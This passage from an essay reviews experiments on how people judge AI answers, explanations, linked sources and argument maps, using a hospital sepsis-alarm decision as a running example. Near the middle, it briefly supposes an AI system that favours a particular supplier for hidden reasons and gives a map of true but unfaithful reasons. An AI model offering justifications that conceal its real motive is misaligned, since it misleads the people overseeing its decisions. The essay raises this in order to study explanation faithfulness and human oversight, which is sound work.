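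An experiment could separate these explanations by putting both kinds of flaw into both kinds of puzzle and giving half the people full sentences in the boxes. If maps mainly expose broken links, a map could help the director see that catching more cases doesn't by itself mean fewer deaths, but she would have to look at the study to discover that the catch rate leaves out many patients who fell ill in their first hour.

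### Getting people to look at the evidence

Many AI systems now link to their sources, which makes this kind of checking easier. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested how such links affect people's answers. They gave 308 people eight two-choice questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong. Each question came with an answer from a fictional AI system that was wrong half the time. Some answers included an explanation, some three links, some both and some neither.

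| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right AI answers accepted | 67% | 78% | 73% | 80% |
| Wrong AI answers accepted | 78% | 83% | 68% | 77% |
| Accuracy if the AI is right half the time | 45% | 48% | 53% | 52% |

People accepted both right and wrong answers more often when the answers came with an explanation. Sources raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, which is what an overseer needs. But the best combination depends on how reliable the AI is. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people reacted the same way, they would score about 74% with both explanations and sources, and 69% with sources alone.

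Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When the AI answer was wrong, people who clicked chose the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had links but didn't click them. Some of that gap may be because more careful people were more likely to click.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share just under half. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. The researchers hadn't planned the contradictions, and those three questions may also have been easier.

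People usually accepted an answer that its own explanation refuted. The Brazil answer draws a wrong conclusion from sound evidence, a flaw that was also common in the verbal puzzles. A map that put the two population figures in boxes directly under the conclusion might prompt more readers to compare them, but the experiment didn't include one.

People look at evidence much more often if it is on the same screen. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people assess an AI system's verdicts on eight claims, such as whether a windmill can ever generate as much energy as it took to build. Everyone could open two documents with a click. Almost two thirds opened both for every claim, and only three people never opened any.

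Participants chose between using the AI system's verdict and doing more research. They used the verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong. One group read explanations of the verdict, another read explanations of why the system was or wasn't certain, and a third read neither. The differences between the groups' choices could easily be due to chance.

Warren and colleagues conclude that access to the evidence helped people judge the verdicts whatever explanation they saw. They may be right, but the experiment can't show this because every group had the documents, and a group without them might have done just as well. The 27% of correct verdicts that people didn't use aren't all cases of under-reliance, because doing more research isn't the same as rejecting a verdict.

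The experiment suggests that explanations partly replace reading the evidence. Of the people who got no explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% in the two groups that got one. Relying on an explanation saves time if it is accurate, but a reader who doesn't open the document won't notice if the explanation misrepresents it.

Reading the documents has risks too. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants took statistics as a sign that a source was respectable. A director could likewise trust a precise catch rate from a badly run study.

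Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) found in *Show Me the Work* that professional fact-checkers want explanations that trace a model's reasoning, cite specific evidence, and point out uncertainty and missing information. A map could do all of this if each factual box opened the relevant passage and empty boxes marked what nobody had checked. In Graphionale, opening a box shows only a longer version of the model's claim.

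### Comparing an AI system's reasoning with an expert's

A hospital might instead test an AI system's map by comparing it with one made by an expert. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026) made a similar comparison using 84 false health claims, each citing a real study. They asked GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3-32B whether the claims were correct and why. When a model gave the right verdict, GPT-5 turned its explanation into a graph, and did the same with an expert's explanation of the same error. Each graph linked the claim to the study's setting and findings, then to a statement of the mismatch and the name of the fallacy.

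Only 10% to 19% of the AI systems' lines of reasoning matched the expert's. The expert objected that one claim about hydroxychloroquine generalised too hastily. The AI system's reasoning included this objection and a second one, that the claim left out relevant evidence. Ghafoor and colleagues counted the second objection as valid. Altogether, they accepted 80% to 87% of the lines of reasoning. These either matched the expert's or were grounded in the study, relevant and sufficient to show that the claim was wrong.

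So a reviewer shouldn't assume that an AI system has made a mistake just because its map differs from an expert's. But the 80% to 87% range may be too high. The three models that wrote the explanations also judged whether the reasoning was relevant and sufficient. One researcher, who knew which model had written each statement, rechecked statements that had failed the grounding test. After this recheck, the share of Qwen3-32B's reasoning counted as grounded in the study but different from the expert's rose from 50% to 81%. The project also didn't test whether people judge a claim better after seeing these graphs.

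### Whose reasons are on the map

A map can be correct without showing how the AI system reached its answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) separates three questions about an explanation: whether people find it sensible, whether it helps them, and whether it reflects what happened inside the model. The Graphionale experiment tested whether explanations helped people, but it couldn't test whether they reflected what happened inside the model, because the researchers supplied the answers and the model wrote reasons to fit them.

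This matters less if the director only wants to know whether to buy the alarm, because she can check whether it reduces deaths even if the AI system recommended it for some other reason. It matters much more if she wants to predict what the system will recommend next, or suspects that it favours a particular supplier. A map of good reasons could then mislead her even if every statement in it were true.

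Graphionale's maps also present one side's case. They show an objection to the chosen answer as a rival answer, then give reasons to reject that rival. In the example of Anna's day, the possibility that she went before work is on the map only to be rejected in another box. A map of a real dispute would include objections that nobody has answered. The experiment is therefore evidence about how people read an AI system's argument, but it provides little evidence about how they read a map of a disagreement.

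### A tree that users can edit

The puzzles and factual questions had known answers, so none of those experiments tested whether a map helps people with value questions. *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing this. Its software, Hippo, displays a model's reasoning as a tree while the model produces it. Hippo pauses to prompt users for their circumstances and preferences, and users can add, change or delete boxes in the tree before the model gives its final response.

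Sixteen people tried Hippo and an editable text version on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take over the finances of parents who are losing the ability to manage them but want to stay independent. On seven-point scales, people felt more in control with Hippo's tree than with the text (5.8 vs. 4.2), more aware of the assumptions in the reasoning (6.3 vs. 4.7) and more confident in their decision (6.1 vs. 5.1).

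These are all self-ratings, which is a serious weakness given that Graphionale's users preferred the worse format both times. It's also unclear whether greater confidence is a benefit, because the dilemmas had no right answers to check it against. The tree version also included questions for users, while the text version didn't, so the questions may have mattered more than the layout. Everyone entered some information about themselves or their views in the tree version, but only four people did so in the text version. One participant said they could edit the text but didn't know where to start.

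Asking the user a question seems a promising way to deal with value cruxes. At the box on false alarms, a map of the sepsis recommendation could prompt the director to enter how many she would accept for each life saved, instead of filling in a number for her. Too many questions would be irritating, and one of Hippo's users said that a model that needs so much confirmation can't be very good. But a single question about the number the decision depends on would take her less than a minute to answer.

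Researchers could test this by giving people a recommendation that assumes, say, that 300 false alarms are acceptable for each life saved. Some people would see the assumption in a paragraph, some in a box on a map, and some as a question they had to answer. The researchers could then count how many people in each group realised that the number was theirs to choose. They would not need to decide which number is right.
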